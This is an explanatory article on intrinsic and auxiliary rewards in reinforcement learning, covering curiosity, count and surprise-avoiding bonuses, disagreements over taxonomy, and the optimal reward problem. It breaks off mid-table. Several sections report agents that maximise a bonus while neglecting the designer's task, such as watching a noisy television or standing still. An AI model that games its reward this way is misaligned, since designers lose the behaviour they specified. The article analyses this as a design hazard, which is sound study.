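# Intrinsic Rewards and the Designer's Objective: Can They Be Analysed Together?

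## What is an auxiliary reward, and what does it do to a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer normally chooses a reward that expresses the task, such as points in a game or distance covered by a robot. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also given agents auxiliary rewards, which are extra rewards for things that are not part of the task, such as reaching an unfamiliar state, making a surprising observation or mastering a new skill. Much of the work on these rewards uses the name intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Barto (2012) describes the animal experiments behind the term in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Under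 some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles that brought them no food.

### The learning problem

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens at each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

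The running example is a ring of four squares. On each square, the agent can step forward or stay put. Stepping from the fourth square to the first completes a lap and earns a reward of 1, and all other actions earn 0.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always step forward". To compare policies one needs a measure of the reward that accumulates over time, and the most common is the discounted return:

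G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. An agent that starts on the first square and always steps forward receives its first unit of reward on the fourth step. With γ = 0.9 that unit is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, and the discounted rewards from all the laps total about 2.12. Some researchers instead use the average reward per step, which is 1/4, or 0.25, for the same policy.

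The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. A value function gives this value for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest value in every state. An agent could calculate an optimal policy if it knew all the transition probabilities and rewards, but usually it does not and has to learn from experience.

Q-learning is a standard way of doing so. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

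Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Chris Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges on the correct values if the agent never stops exploring while its choices become greedy in the limit, a result that *When to Go, and When to Explore* (2022) restates. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) states the demanding part of this condition, which is that the agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often.

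Even on the ring, learning starts slowly. Suppose every entry begins at 0, α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the agent happens to walk forward. The first lap changes only the entry for the last step, which rises to 0.1. The second lap raises the entry for the step before it to 0.009. The first square's entry for stepping forward stays at 0 until the fourth lap. Until then, it equals the entry for standing still, so the agent has no basis for preferring to walk from that square.

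With only four squares, a few random steps will complete a lap. In a large environment, an agent may never find the reward by chance. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) reports that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table, fails most of the time when rewards are scattered through the environment. This is the main practical reason for adding another kind of reward.

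### Two jobs for one function

In the conventional set-up, the reward function has two roles. The designer uses it to judge behaviour, so an agent that completes more laps is a better agent. The learning algorithm uses it at every step to decide which entries to raise and which to lower. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these roles evaluation and guidance, and point out that the conventional approach confounds them by giving both to the same function.

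Mathematically, the designer can use one reward function to evaluate the agent and give the agent a different one. The optimal reward problem is to find the function that makes a given agent do best by the designer's measure. Singh, Lewis and colleagues framed this problem in evolutionary terms in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

The designer's objective is the measure by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour; papers also call it fitness, objective reward, task reward or extrinsic reward. The agent reward is the signal that the agent's algorithm maximises. An auxiliary reward is any part of the agent reward that is not part of the designer's objective, so it only guides the agent's learning. If an agent on the ring collects a large bonus for trying unfamiliar actions but never completes a lap, the designer gives it no credit for the bonus.

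Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* advises that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. Auxiliary rewards fit poorly with this advice because they are very often hints about how. For example, a bonus for unfamiliar states reflects a guess that exploring will help the agent find whatever the task rewards.

Auxiliary rewards differ in where their information comes from. A shaping reward speeds up learning of one particular task and typically draws on the designer's knowledge of that task. On the ring, it might be a small reward for each square the agent moves closer to the end of the lap. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own history, knowledge or abilities, such as a record of which squares it has visited. Experts don't have to redesign it for every task, which Aubret and colleagues count among its main attractions.

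Aubret and colleagues, following the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, call a reward intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information regardless of what they mean. An extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience there. A lap of the ring earns 1 unit on the first day and on the hundredth, whereas a novelty bonus shrinks as the squares become familiar. The terms do not mean that one kind of reward arises inside the agent and the other outside. Barto notes that the mechanism that issues an animal's reward signals is part of its nervous system, so in this sense even the reward for food comes from within. Aubret and colleagues class hunger as internal but still extrinsic.

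The learning algorithm treats all of these rewards alike. Barto bases the approach on the idea that the same learning and action-selection processes can run on either intrinsic or extrinsic rewards, so building an intrinsically motivated agent comes down to specifying how to generate the reward.

### The composite reward

Most designers who use an auxiliary reward still want the agent to do the task, so they add the two together:

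r = r_designer + β·r_auxiliary

This is the composite reward, in which the weight β sets how much the auxiliary reward counts. At β = 0 the agent learns from the designer's reward alone, and as β grows, the designer's reward makes up a smaller share of what the agent maximises. Aubret and colleagues describe a weighted sum as the main way of bringing an intrinsic reward into reinforcement learning. Their version has a separate weight on each term, but if the weight on the designer's reward is positive, dividing the sum by it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives the single weight β. If that weight is 0, the agent learns from the auxiliary reward alone.

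### Curiosity, exploration and skill

The auxiliary rewards that matter most for the question of a common analysis fall into three families.

Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's predictions. The agent learns a model of what will happen next, and its bonus is either the model's prediction error or the learning progress, which is how much the model has improved. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines surprise as the divergence between the environment's true transition probabilities and those in the agent's model, then derives an approximation of each type of bonus. Both produced efficient exploration on several hard benchmarks. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) bases the bonus on how much a surprise differs from earlier surprises.

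Exploration rewards depend on where the agent has been or on how varied its behaviour is. A count-based bonus may equal 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) uses recency instead. Its bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state, so it is 0 for an immediate repetition and 0.9 after ten steps. Other designers reward entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads itself over actions or states. In Yuan's example, a policy that chooses four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has an entropy of 1.28, against 1.39 for one that chooses evenly.

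Skill rewards depend on what the agent can bring about. The agent may earn them for reaching a subgoal, producing behaviours that an observer could tell apart, or gaining control over its environment. Barto connects these rewards with the psychologist Robert White's idea of competence, a broad set of abilities that no single task requires but many later tasks can use.

The families overlap. In random network distillation, a widely used method, one neural network learns to reproduce the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which also measures novelty because it is large for inputs unlike those the agent has seen before. Yuan lists the method under prediction error in one chapter and under novelty in another. Researchers value such bonuses because they can improve performance. In a comparison Yuan presents on six Atari games with very sparse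 rewards, the method scored well above PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*.

### The loop and the television

A bonus can also lead the agent away from the task. Suppose a flickering television hangs over the first square of the ring. An agent that stays there sees a picture it cannot predict and earns a novelty bonus of 0.5 on every step, but no designer reward. Walking the loop still earns 1 unit of designer reward per lap and no bonus.

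The bonus never fades because the picture never becomes predictable. This account is simplified, but Yuan describes a similar problem in practice, a "television dilemma" in which an agent rewarded for prediction error hovers in one novel state and stops exploring.

Under the designer's objective, walking averages 0.25 per step and watching averages 0, so walking is better. Under the composite reward, walking still averages 0.25, since it earns no bonus, while watching averages 0.5β. The two are equal at β = 0.5. With β = 0.2, watching averages only 0.1 per step, and walking remains the better policy. With β = 1, watching averages 0.5, twice as much as walking.

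An agent that mixes the two, walking one lap and then watching for a while, earns a weighted average of 0.25 and 0.5β, which can never exceed the larger of them. Above the threshold, the policy that maximises the composite reward is therefore to watch forever and never complete another lap.

The exact threshold depends on how one adds up reward over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking from the first square is worth about 2.12, as before, and watching the television for ever is worth 5β, so watching is worth more once β passes roughly 0.42. Discounting favours the television because the bonus arrives at once, while the lap takes four steps.

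More learning would not correct this. The convergence result for Q-learning holds for any fixed reward, and with β = 1 an agent that follows a fully converged table stays in front of the screen. At a low weight the problem is temporary. With β = 0.2 and the same step size as before, one step of watching raises the entry for staying put to 0.01 while the entry for walking is still 0, so the agent may well linger at first. Given enough exploration, it will end up walking.

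One kind of auxiliary reward, potential-based shaping, avoids this risk. It adds the discounted change in a number assigned to each state, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Yuan notes that intrinsic rewards need not take this form and so may change the optimal policy, although in experiments they have often helped agents explore efficiently and learn better policies. The television example shows that a composite reward can rank policies differently from how the designer would, but not how often the harm outweighs the benefit.

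## Why is there no consistent analysis of intrinsic rewards?

Measuring how often auxiliary rewards do more harm than good would require comparing many of them by the same standards, but researchers have not agreed on standards for intrinsic rewards. They define "intrinsic" in incompatible ways, sort the same reward into different classes and judge success by different measures. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the computational meaning of intrinsic motivation was "murky and controversial", and later work has not settled it.

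### What makes a reward intrinsic?

The most obvious definition is that extrinsic reward signals come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside. Singh and colleagues reject it because the agent in reinforcement learning is only the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal or robot. Its environment therefore includes the animal's own muscles and the brain circuits that produce reward signals, so by this definition even the reward for food would be intrinsic.

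The same is true of robots. Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that a designer rarely finds a critic in the world to score the robot, and so has to build one. On the ring of four squares, the reward for a lap comes from a lap counter that the designer installs, just as a novelty bonus comes from a visit counter.

Asking where the information behind the signal comes from doesn't help, because it can come from both inside and outside the animal or agent. The reward an animal gets from food depends on both the food and the animal's hunger. The term "intrinsically motivated" first appeared in a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow on monkeys that worked at mechanical puzzles, and Singh and colleagues note that the activity's appeal must have depended partly on the puzzles. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, make the same point about artificial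 curiosity, which depends on both outside events and the agent's ability to predict them.

Another definition equates intrinsic rewards with secondary rewards, which become rewarding through learning. It goes back to the drive theory Clark Hull developed in the 1940s and early 1950s. Hull held that animals act to reduce a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that whatever reduces a drive is a primary reward. If an animal repeatedly meets a neutral stimulus together with a primary reward, the stimulus becomes rewarding too. On this theory, a rat likes to explore because exploring has led it to food before.

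Reinforcement learning has a close counterpart. Barto explains that in many algorithms, a rise in the predicted return acts as a reward. For example, an agent that has learned to walk the ring, with a discount factor of 0.9, predicts a return of about 2.62 from the third square and 2.91 from the fourth. This rise acts as a reward for reaching the fourth square, although the reward for the step itself is zero.

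Evidence from children and animals counts against this definition. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with food or comfort. Secondary rewards also lose their effect unless the animal keeps meeting them alongside the primary reward, but the chance to explore keeps its effect without this pairing. Rats will cross electrified grids to reach an unfamiliar space, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne concluded from such findings that exploration was unlikely to derive from hunger, thirst, pain and the like. Singh and colleagues accept that exploration helps animals to survive, but claim that evolution built in the motivation, so the animal does not have to learn it.

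A machine designer could ignore the animals and use the word differently, but the definition would then exclude most of what the literature calls intrinsic. The agent receives a count-based bonus on its first step, before it has learned to predict any return, so the bonus is a primary reward, as is a bonus for prediction error.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no computational feature cleanly separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. Instead, the rewarded behaviours vary by degree in how directly they contribute to evolutionary success. Eating, for example, contributes more directly than playing with objects.

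Later authors have kept looking for a sharper distinction. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* requires an intrinsic reward to be independent of advance knowledge about the task. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, asks instead whether the motivation comes from the agent's architecture or from learned associations between actions and rewards. Hunger is part of an animal's architecture and needs no such learning, so under Kiefer's wording it seems to be intrinsic, but Aubret and colleagues class it as extrinsic.

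Psychologists have not agreed on what an intrinsic reward should be given for either. Some added a curiosity drive or a manipulation drive to Hull's list of drives. As Barto recounts, Robert White objected in 1959 that these are not drives in Hull's sense. They do not arise from a bodily need, no act of consumption ends them, and an animal may find an increase in them rewarding, as when it seeks out novelty.

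Other psychologists proposed that animals prefer an intermediate level of stimulation. In a 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise, rats could choose between two loops of a figure-eight runway. Horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop looked nearly constant to a running rat, while vertical stripes on the other gave it a changing view. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, and few rats switched the other way. Berlyne similarly held that moderate novelty is the most pleasant and that too much is unpleasant. If that is right, neither "seek novelty" nor "avoid novelty" is a good general rule, and the best amount of novelty changes as the animal learns.

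### One reward, several classes

Without an agreed definition, researchers have tried to organise the field by classifying the rewards already in use. An influential scheme by Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) has three classes. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the agent can model its environment, and competence-based rewards depend on how well it can achieve goals. Morphological rewards depend on patterns in what the agent is currently sensing, regardless of what it can predict or do.

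The distinction between knowledge-based and competence-based rewards has been hard to apply consistently. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* classifies a reward for improving predictions as knowledge-based. *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications* defines knowledge-based rewards by the error in the robot's predictions and competence-based rewards by "learning progress". The two papers may refer to different kinds of progress, but a reader who knows only that a robot gets a reward for learning progress can't tell which class the reward belongs to.

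Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, starts instead from a single principle. An agent should try to compress the record of its experience, and its reward is compression progress, the amount by which learning shortens that record. If an agent needs 1,000 bits to store its recent observations, then notices a repeating pattern that lets it store them in 600, it earns a reward of 400. Random static yields no reward because no amount of learning will shorten it, and a pattern the agent has already mastered yields no further reward. Schmidhuber's earlier curiosity reward worked similarly. Barto and colleagues stress that the agent earned it by improving its predictions, not by making correct ones.

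Barto calls the compression theory a modern descendant of the theories of intermediate stimulation, but he disagrees with Schmidhuber about what intrinsic motivation is for. As Barto reads him, Schmidhuber thinks its sole purpose is to help the agent learn a model of the world that predicts accurately. Barto instead emphasises competence in White's sense, for which limited, local models are enough. Schmidhuber's view therefore suggests testing a reward by measuring how accurately the agent predicts, while Barto's suggests measuring how well the agent copes with a range of later tasks.

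Aubret and colleagues give a more mathematical classification. They describe each class by a mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains when Y is known. Suppose X is the agent's square on the ring, with all four equally likely, and Y is a sensor reading that shows only which half of the ring the agent is on. Then H(X) is 2 bits and H(X | Y) is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

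In this scheme, surprise is the information that the next state carries about how the environment works, given what the agent has observed so far. Novelty is the information shared between the states the agent visits and its internal representation of them. Skill learning is the information shared between the agent's goal and the path it takes, so it is high when an observer could work out the goal from the path.

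These formulas cover many methods, although Aubret and colleagues restrict their survey to deep reinforcement learning and to motivations related to information theory. They do not settle where familiar rewards belong. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, list seven earlier surveys with differing taxonomies and then add subdivisions of their own, based on the kind of diversity a reward encourages. Three common rewards fall into the following classes:

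| Reward | Yuan | Aubret and colleagues | Kayal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | Novelty | Surprise | Diversity of states |
| Prediction error | Prediction error | Surprise | Diversity of states and dynamics |
| Bonus for distinguishable skills | No class | Skill learning | Diversity of skills |

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an intrinsic reward. Yuan treats a bonus for the entropy of the agent's actions as a classical exploration strategy, in a separate chapter from intrinsic rewards, while Kayal and colleagues count it as an intrinsic reward. These choices affect generalisations about a class of rewards. For example, whether novelty works better than surprise depends partly on which of the two categories includes the count-based bonus.

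### Seeking surprise and avoiding it

Most intrinsic rewards encourage the agent to look for something new. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward it for doing the opposite. As the agent acts, it keeps an estimate p(s) of how likely it is to be in each state, based on the states it has visited so far in the episode. Its reward on reaching a state is

r = log p(s)

The reward log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s, is close to 0 for a state the agent almost always occupies and strongly negative for a rare one. It is about −0.69 if p(s) is 0.5 and about −4.61 if p(s) is 0.01. One of the novelty rewards that Aubret and colleagues list is minus the logarithm of a state's estimated density, so the two rewards differ only in sign, apart from how one estimates the probabilities.

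Both count as intrinsic by the usual descriptions, since each depends on the agent's own history. Berseth and colleagues took inspiration from the free energy principle, a theory that organisms act to keep their surroundings predictable. Kiefer includes active inference, which belongs to the same body of work, among the formal accounts of intrinsic motivation.

According to Berseth and colleagues, whether the reward for surprise should be positive or negative depends on the environment. In a stable environment, little happens unless the agent acts, so an agent that seeks novelty has to act purposefully, while one that avoids surprise can do nothing. In an unstable environment, new things happen whatever the agent does, so a novelty-seeking agent can just watch, and an agent that avoids surprise has to work to keep things orderly. In *Tetris*, for example, blocks pile up in random configurations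 unless a skilled player clears them.

Their experiments used *Tetris*, two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, a maze with pursuing enemies and a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright. With no task reward, agents learned to play *Tetris*, shoot enemies and keep their balance. Adding the surprise-avoiding reward to a task reward sped up learning substantially more than adding novelty-seeking rewards did. The researchers chose these environments because they were unstable, so the results support their explanation but not a general preference for avoiding surprise.

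A surprise-avoiding reward can go wrong in a stable environment, such as the ring without its television. An agent that stands still soon expects to be where it is, so its surprise-avoiding reward is close to 0. An agent that walks spends a quarter of its time on each square, so it receives log 0.25, or about −1.39, on every step. If this reward is added to the lap reward with weight β, walking averages 0.25 − 1.39β per step and standing still averages 0. When β is above about 0.18, the agent does best by never moving.

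Designers don't always make clear whether avoiding surprise is a means or an end. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds a weighted surprise-avoiding reward to the usual reward of an agent that influences people's energy use. It gives as one reason that stability is desirable for the people, which sounds like part of the designer's objective. It also suggests that predictable behaviour may help the agent learn, which would make the reward auxiliary. A single weight covers both reasons, so it is hard to say what would make that weight correct.

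### Different measures of success

Even the early papers measured different things. According to Sorg's review of them, Schmidhuber reported both better performance on an external task and faster learning of a world model. Duff's "Optimal Probe" (2003) aimed only to learn as quickly as possible how its environment worked. Researchers who rewarded agents for acquiring skills measured how fast the skills developed. Oudeyer and his collaborators set no task, and showed that their agents learned the most learnable stimuli before moving on to more complex ones. These are all reasonable goals, but success by one measure is weak evidence of success by another.

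The noisy-television experiments show how much depends on the measure. Burda and colleagues (2018) studied agents whose bonus was the error in predicting their next observation. Aubret and colleagues report that predicting raw images worked badly when the state space was large, because the pixel distance between two images is nearly meaningless. Predicting features extracted by a random neural network was very competitive, but these features generalised poorly when the environment changed. Burda and colleagues also found that random noise in a 3D environment attracted the agent, which watched it passively, just as the agent on the ring watched its television.

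The intrinsic curiosity module removes some of this noise. It trains a network to infer the agent's action from two successive observations, and it measures prediction error only in the features this network learns. This excludes flickering unrelated to the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues found that the method was still vulnerable to randomness caused by the agent's own actions, for example if the agent had a remote control that switched the television to a random channel.

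As on the ring, the agent earns a high bonus and does badly only by some other measure, such as how much of the environment it explores or whether it learns anything useful for a task. The experimenter has to supply that measure, because the bonus does not contain it.

Results can be hard to compare even when studies use the same measure. Taiga and colleagues scored exploration methods by their return on Atari games, a standard set of tests. According to Kayal and colleagues, that study compared the intrinsic curiosity module with random network distillation, with pseudo-counts, which estimate visit counts in large state spaces, and with a method that adds noise to the agent's neural network. None of them outperformed ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action some of the time. Yet random network distillation beat PPO on two games in Yuan's comparison. Both findings can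 be right, because Yuan's comparison covers only games with very sparse rewards and uses a different baseline. A claim such as "this bonus helps on Atari" therefore means little unless it specifies the games and the baseline.

Implementation may account for some of the differences. *RLeXplore* (2024) provides eight intrinsic rewards in one software framework and standardises choices such as how to rescale the rewards and set the networks' initial weights. It covers only rewards for acquiring knowledge, so it can't be used to compare them with rewards for learning skills.

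Laskin and colleagues did compare the two kinds on simulated control tasks, but with a different test. As Kayal and colleagues describe it, the agents first trained without any task reward, and the researchers then measured how quickly the agents adapted to various tasks. This is a good test of preparation for unknown tasks, but it does not measure how well an intrinsic reward works alongside a task reward, which is how designers use it in a composite reward.

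Results also depend on whether a bonus counts visits within the current episode or over the agent's whole lifetime. Wang and colleagues found that episodic bonuses did more for exploration than lifelong ones in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds whose layouts change between episodes. In other environments, Henaff and colleagues found that episodic bonuses tended to do better when episodes had little in common, while lifelong bonuses were effective when episodes shared more structure.

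### One experiment, two rankings

Kayal and colleagues tried to compare knowledge and skill rewards under the same conditions. They trained agents on four MiniGrid environments, from an empty room to one where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. Depending on the condition, agents received either a compact encoding of the visible part of the grid or a colour image of it. Every agent learned with PPO for 40 million frames, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

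They tested a count-based bonus, the intrinsic curiosity module, a bonus for the entropy of the agent's actions, and DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need". In DIAYN, the agent draws a random skill label at the start of each episode. A second network predicts the label from the states the agent visits, and the agent gets more reward when the label is easier to predict. Besides task return, the researchers recorded how many different observations and grid positions the agents reached, how random their actions were, and how soon they found the reward.

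With the compact encoding, the count-based bonus gave the best return in every environment, followed by the curiosity module. On the largest key-and-door task, the other two methods and plain PPO did poorly. With images, the count-based bonus did badly on most tasks, probably because the method for grouping similar images before counting them missed the features that mattered. The entropy bonus was affected less and did slightly better on two tasks, but it was not reliably good either.

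With the compact encoding, DIAYN's agents covered more observations and positions than any others in three of the four environments, but their average return was lower than that of PPO with no intrinsic reward. In those three environments, a researcher would rank DIAYN first by coverage but last by return.

The comparison was not quite equal, because Kayal and colleagues trained DIAYN agents on the intrinsic reward alone for 25 million frames and then on the task reward for 15 million, whereas the other agents had the task reward throughout. They kept DIAYN's reward separate because it can conflict with the task reward. They also limit their conclusion to MiniGrid and note that diverse skills may help with robustness or adaptation elsewhere. Even so, these results do not support choosing one intrinsic reward for every purpose. Counting worked best where states were easy to tell apart, and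 it lost its advantage when the form of the observations changed.

### Sorg's diagnosis

Some researchers have looked for a common formula behind intrinsic rewards. Kayal and colleagues describe a framework by Lin and Jabri that treats existing intrinsic rewards as special cases of one prediction problem, and another by Zahavy and colleagues that interprets several methods as a game between the agent and an opponent that sets the agent's costs. Kiefer presents various accounts of intrinsic motivation as forms of constrained entropy maximisation. This work helps to explain how the rewards are related, but a designer can't choose a reward for a particular purpose from a shared formula alone.

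Sorg argued in 2011 that earlier work had no formal framework for evaluating and comparing choices of reward function because it did not formally separate the agent's preferences from the designer's. For the same reason, he argued, research on intrinsic motivation had made a promising start but had "lacked a consistent analysis."

The later DIAYN result fits this diagnosis well, because whether its reward was a good choice depends on whether the designer wanted coverage or return, and no further measurements of the agent could decide that. The Atari results fit it less well, because the researchers had settled on task return and still reached different conclusions with different games and baselines. Sorg's account allows for this, since he holds that the best reward depends on the agent and the environment as well as on the designer's objective. Separating the two sets of preferences would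 therefore give "which reward is best?" a definite meaning for a particular designer, agent and environment, though it would not produce one ranking of intrinsic rewards.

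## What changes when the agent's goals are separated from the designer's?

Once the agent's reward and the designer's objective are separate functions, the designer can treat the reward like any other setting of the agent, such as the step size, and ask which choice works best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalised this question as an optimisation problem, with evolution in the designer's place. Earlier proposals, such as Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, took the extrinsic reward as given and did not explain where the intrinsic reward came from.

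### The optimal reward problem

The problem has four parts:

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, its internal representations and all its settings except the reward function.
- R_A is the set of reward functions under consideration. Each one assigns a number to features of what the agent has observed and done so far.
- P is a probability distribution over the environments in which the agent may find itself.
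- F is the fitness function, which plays the part of the designer's objective. It takes the history h of a whole lifetime, meaning the full sequence of observations and actions, and returns a single score.

The designer gives agent A a reward function r from R_A and places it in an environment drawn at random from P. The agent learns and acts for a lifetime, which produces a history h, and F scores that history. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score:

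r* = argmax over r in R_A of E[F(h)]

"Argmax" means the choice of r that makes the expression largest, and E is the average over the possible environments, the chance events in them and the agent's random choices.

The reward the agent collects does not appear in this formula, so a reward function can do well only by making the agent behave in ways that score highly under F.

In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues stress that the definition assumes little. A can be any agent that uses a reward to guide its behaviour, and F can be any function that scores histories. The environments no longer have to be Markovian, as they did in the 2009 version. The agent must be able to represent every function in R_A, and R_A must include the fitness-based reward, which translates F into a reward as directly as possible. If F is the number of children an animal has, the fitness-based reward is 1 for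 each birth and 0 for everything else. For an artificial agent, the fitness-based reward is the designer's own reward.

Sorg restates the problem for a human designer. He uses a single environment instead of a distribution, which is equivalent because a single environment can begin with a coin toss that determines the rest. He also splits the designer's objective into a reward for each step and a rule for adding up the rewards, and the agent may use a different rule. For example, designers often judge a Q-learning agent by its undiscounted total reward, while the agent maximises a discounted total because Q-learning needs discounting to converge in many environments. Sorg assumes throughout that designers know what they want, though he admits this is often untrue in practice.

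### Two nested searches

Finding r* involves one search inside another. The outer search is for a reward function that works well across the environments in P. The inner search takes place within a single lifetime, as the agent uses the reward function it was given to look for good behaviour in its environment.

Singh and colleagues expect the two searches to pick up different regularities. In one of their simulated worlds, food is always inside closed boxes, but the boxes are in different corners from one environment to the next. A reward for opening boxes is useful in every environment, so the outer search can find it. The way to the boxes varies, so the agent has to learn it within its lifetime and store it in its value function.

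The outer search can also adapt the reward to the agent, because the agent is the same in every environment. If the agent has a poor memory or plans only a short way ahead, a reward that compensates for this will help it everywhere.

Singh and colleagues ran the outer search almost exhaustively. For each candidate reward, they sampled an environment, ran a new agent there for one lifetime and recorded its fitness, then repeated this in other environments and averaged the results. In the world with the boxes, they tried 54,000 reward functions, and each lifetime lasted at least 10,000 steps. They ran many lifetimes per candidate, and even one each would have required at least 540 million steps.

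### One scale for different rewards

In these terms, every intrinsic reward is a candidate for the reward that makes this agent score highest on F. A designer can therefore compare a curiosity reward with an exploration reward without first deciding what makes a reward intrinsic or which class each one belongs to.

To see how such a comparison works on the ring, suppose that the agent starts on the first square and knows how the ring works, but looks only one step ahead. It takes whichever action brings the larger immediate reward, and chooses at random if the rewards are equal. F is the average number of laps per step over a long lifetime. Half of the environments are the plain ring, and half have a television over the first square.

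With only the lap reward, walking and standing still have equal value to the agent on the first three squares, so it takes two steps on average to leave each one. On the fourth square, it detects the reward and walks on at once. A lap therefore takes 7 steps on average, for a fitness of 1/7, or about 0.143. The table compares this with the fitness after adding three auxiliary rewards, each with any positive weight.

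| Auxiliary reward | Plain ring | Ring with television | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Count-based bonus, 1/√N for each square | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prediction error | 0.143 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Surprise avoidance, log p(s) for each square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count-based bonus is best because, on each of the first three squares, the agent has visited the next square less often than its current one. It therefore always walks, which is the best possible policy. The prediction-error bonus makes no difference on the plain ring, where the agent has nothing left to predict, but on the other ring it keeps the agent in front of the television. The surprise-avoiding reward makes the agent stand still on the first square, the only one it has seen.

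This ranking holds only for this agent, these environments and this F. If the agent looks four steps ahead and discounts later rewards, it sees the lap reward from every square, and the lap reward alone gives 0.25. If the designer wants the agent to stay where it is, surprise avoidance moves from last to first. The optimal reward problem leaves the choice of F to the designer.

### Earlier rewards as special cases

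Sorg claims that the optimal reward problem unifies earlier approaches, because one can see them as solutions to constrained versions of it. The constraint is usually on the agent's reward, R_A. Research on potential-based shaping, for example, considers only rewards that differ from the designer's by a potential-based term.

Schmidhuber's curiosity reward, which the agent receives for reducing the error of its world model, fits the scheme as follows. A is an agent that learns such a model. R_A contains the designer's reward plus β times the reduction in error, for every β ≥ 0. P is the test environment, and F is the return on the external task. The problem is to find the best β. If the best β is 0, curiosity does not help this agent with this task.

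Schmidhuber also reported that the model was learned faster, but measuring this requires a different objective F. Sorg thinks the designer's objective can easily be extended to cover the quality of what an agent has learned. The model is not part of the history, but a designer who knows the learning algorithm can usually run it again on the same history and test the model it produces. The same curiosity reward is then a candidate in a version of the problem with the new objective, where it may well do better.

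Sorg's example of an exploration reward comes from Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto, who in 2006 rewarded an agent in proportion to the change in its estimate of the current state's value. They showed that this led to effective exploration if the agent had an unevaluated period. In Sorg's terms, F excludes everything before a certain time. On the ring, F might exclude the first 1,000 steps and count the laps in the next 9,000. Because a reward in R_A may depend on the history, it can consist of the exploration bonus for the first 1,000 steps and the lap reward after that. The agent loses nothing under F by exploring early on, so the bonus only has to leave it better prepared for the steps from 1,001 onwards.

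These translations specify what the original work left open, but they do not show that the original rewards were optimal. Sorg is more careful in his detailed review, where he writes that earlier rewards may or may not be solutions to a particular optimal reward problem. This caution is needed because any reward is a solution if the set of candidates, R_A, is narrow enough. If R_A contains only the designer's reward and one badly chosen bonus, the bonus is a solution as long as it does better than the designer's reward. Calling a reward a solution is therefore informative only if R_A includes serious alternatives.

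### Six types of agent

Separating the agent's goals from the designer's lets us ask when the designer benefits from making them different. Sorg and colleagues call the agent's reward "confounded" if it is the same as the designer's, and they call giving the agent a different reward "breaking the confound". They accept that confounding is a powerful and simple constraint, and that giving it up complicates design. To find out what the designer gains in return, they define six types of agent, which differ in their reward and in other settings, such as planning depth or step size. The letters that label these types are unrelated to the A and F in the formula.

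| | The designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | Type A | Type B | Type C |
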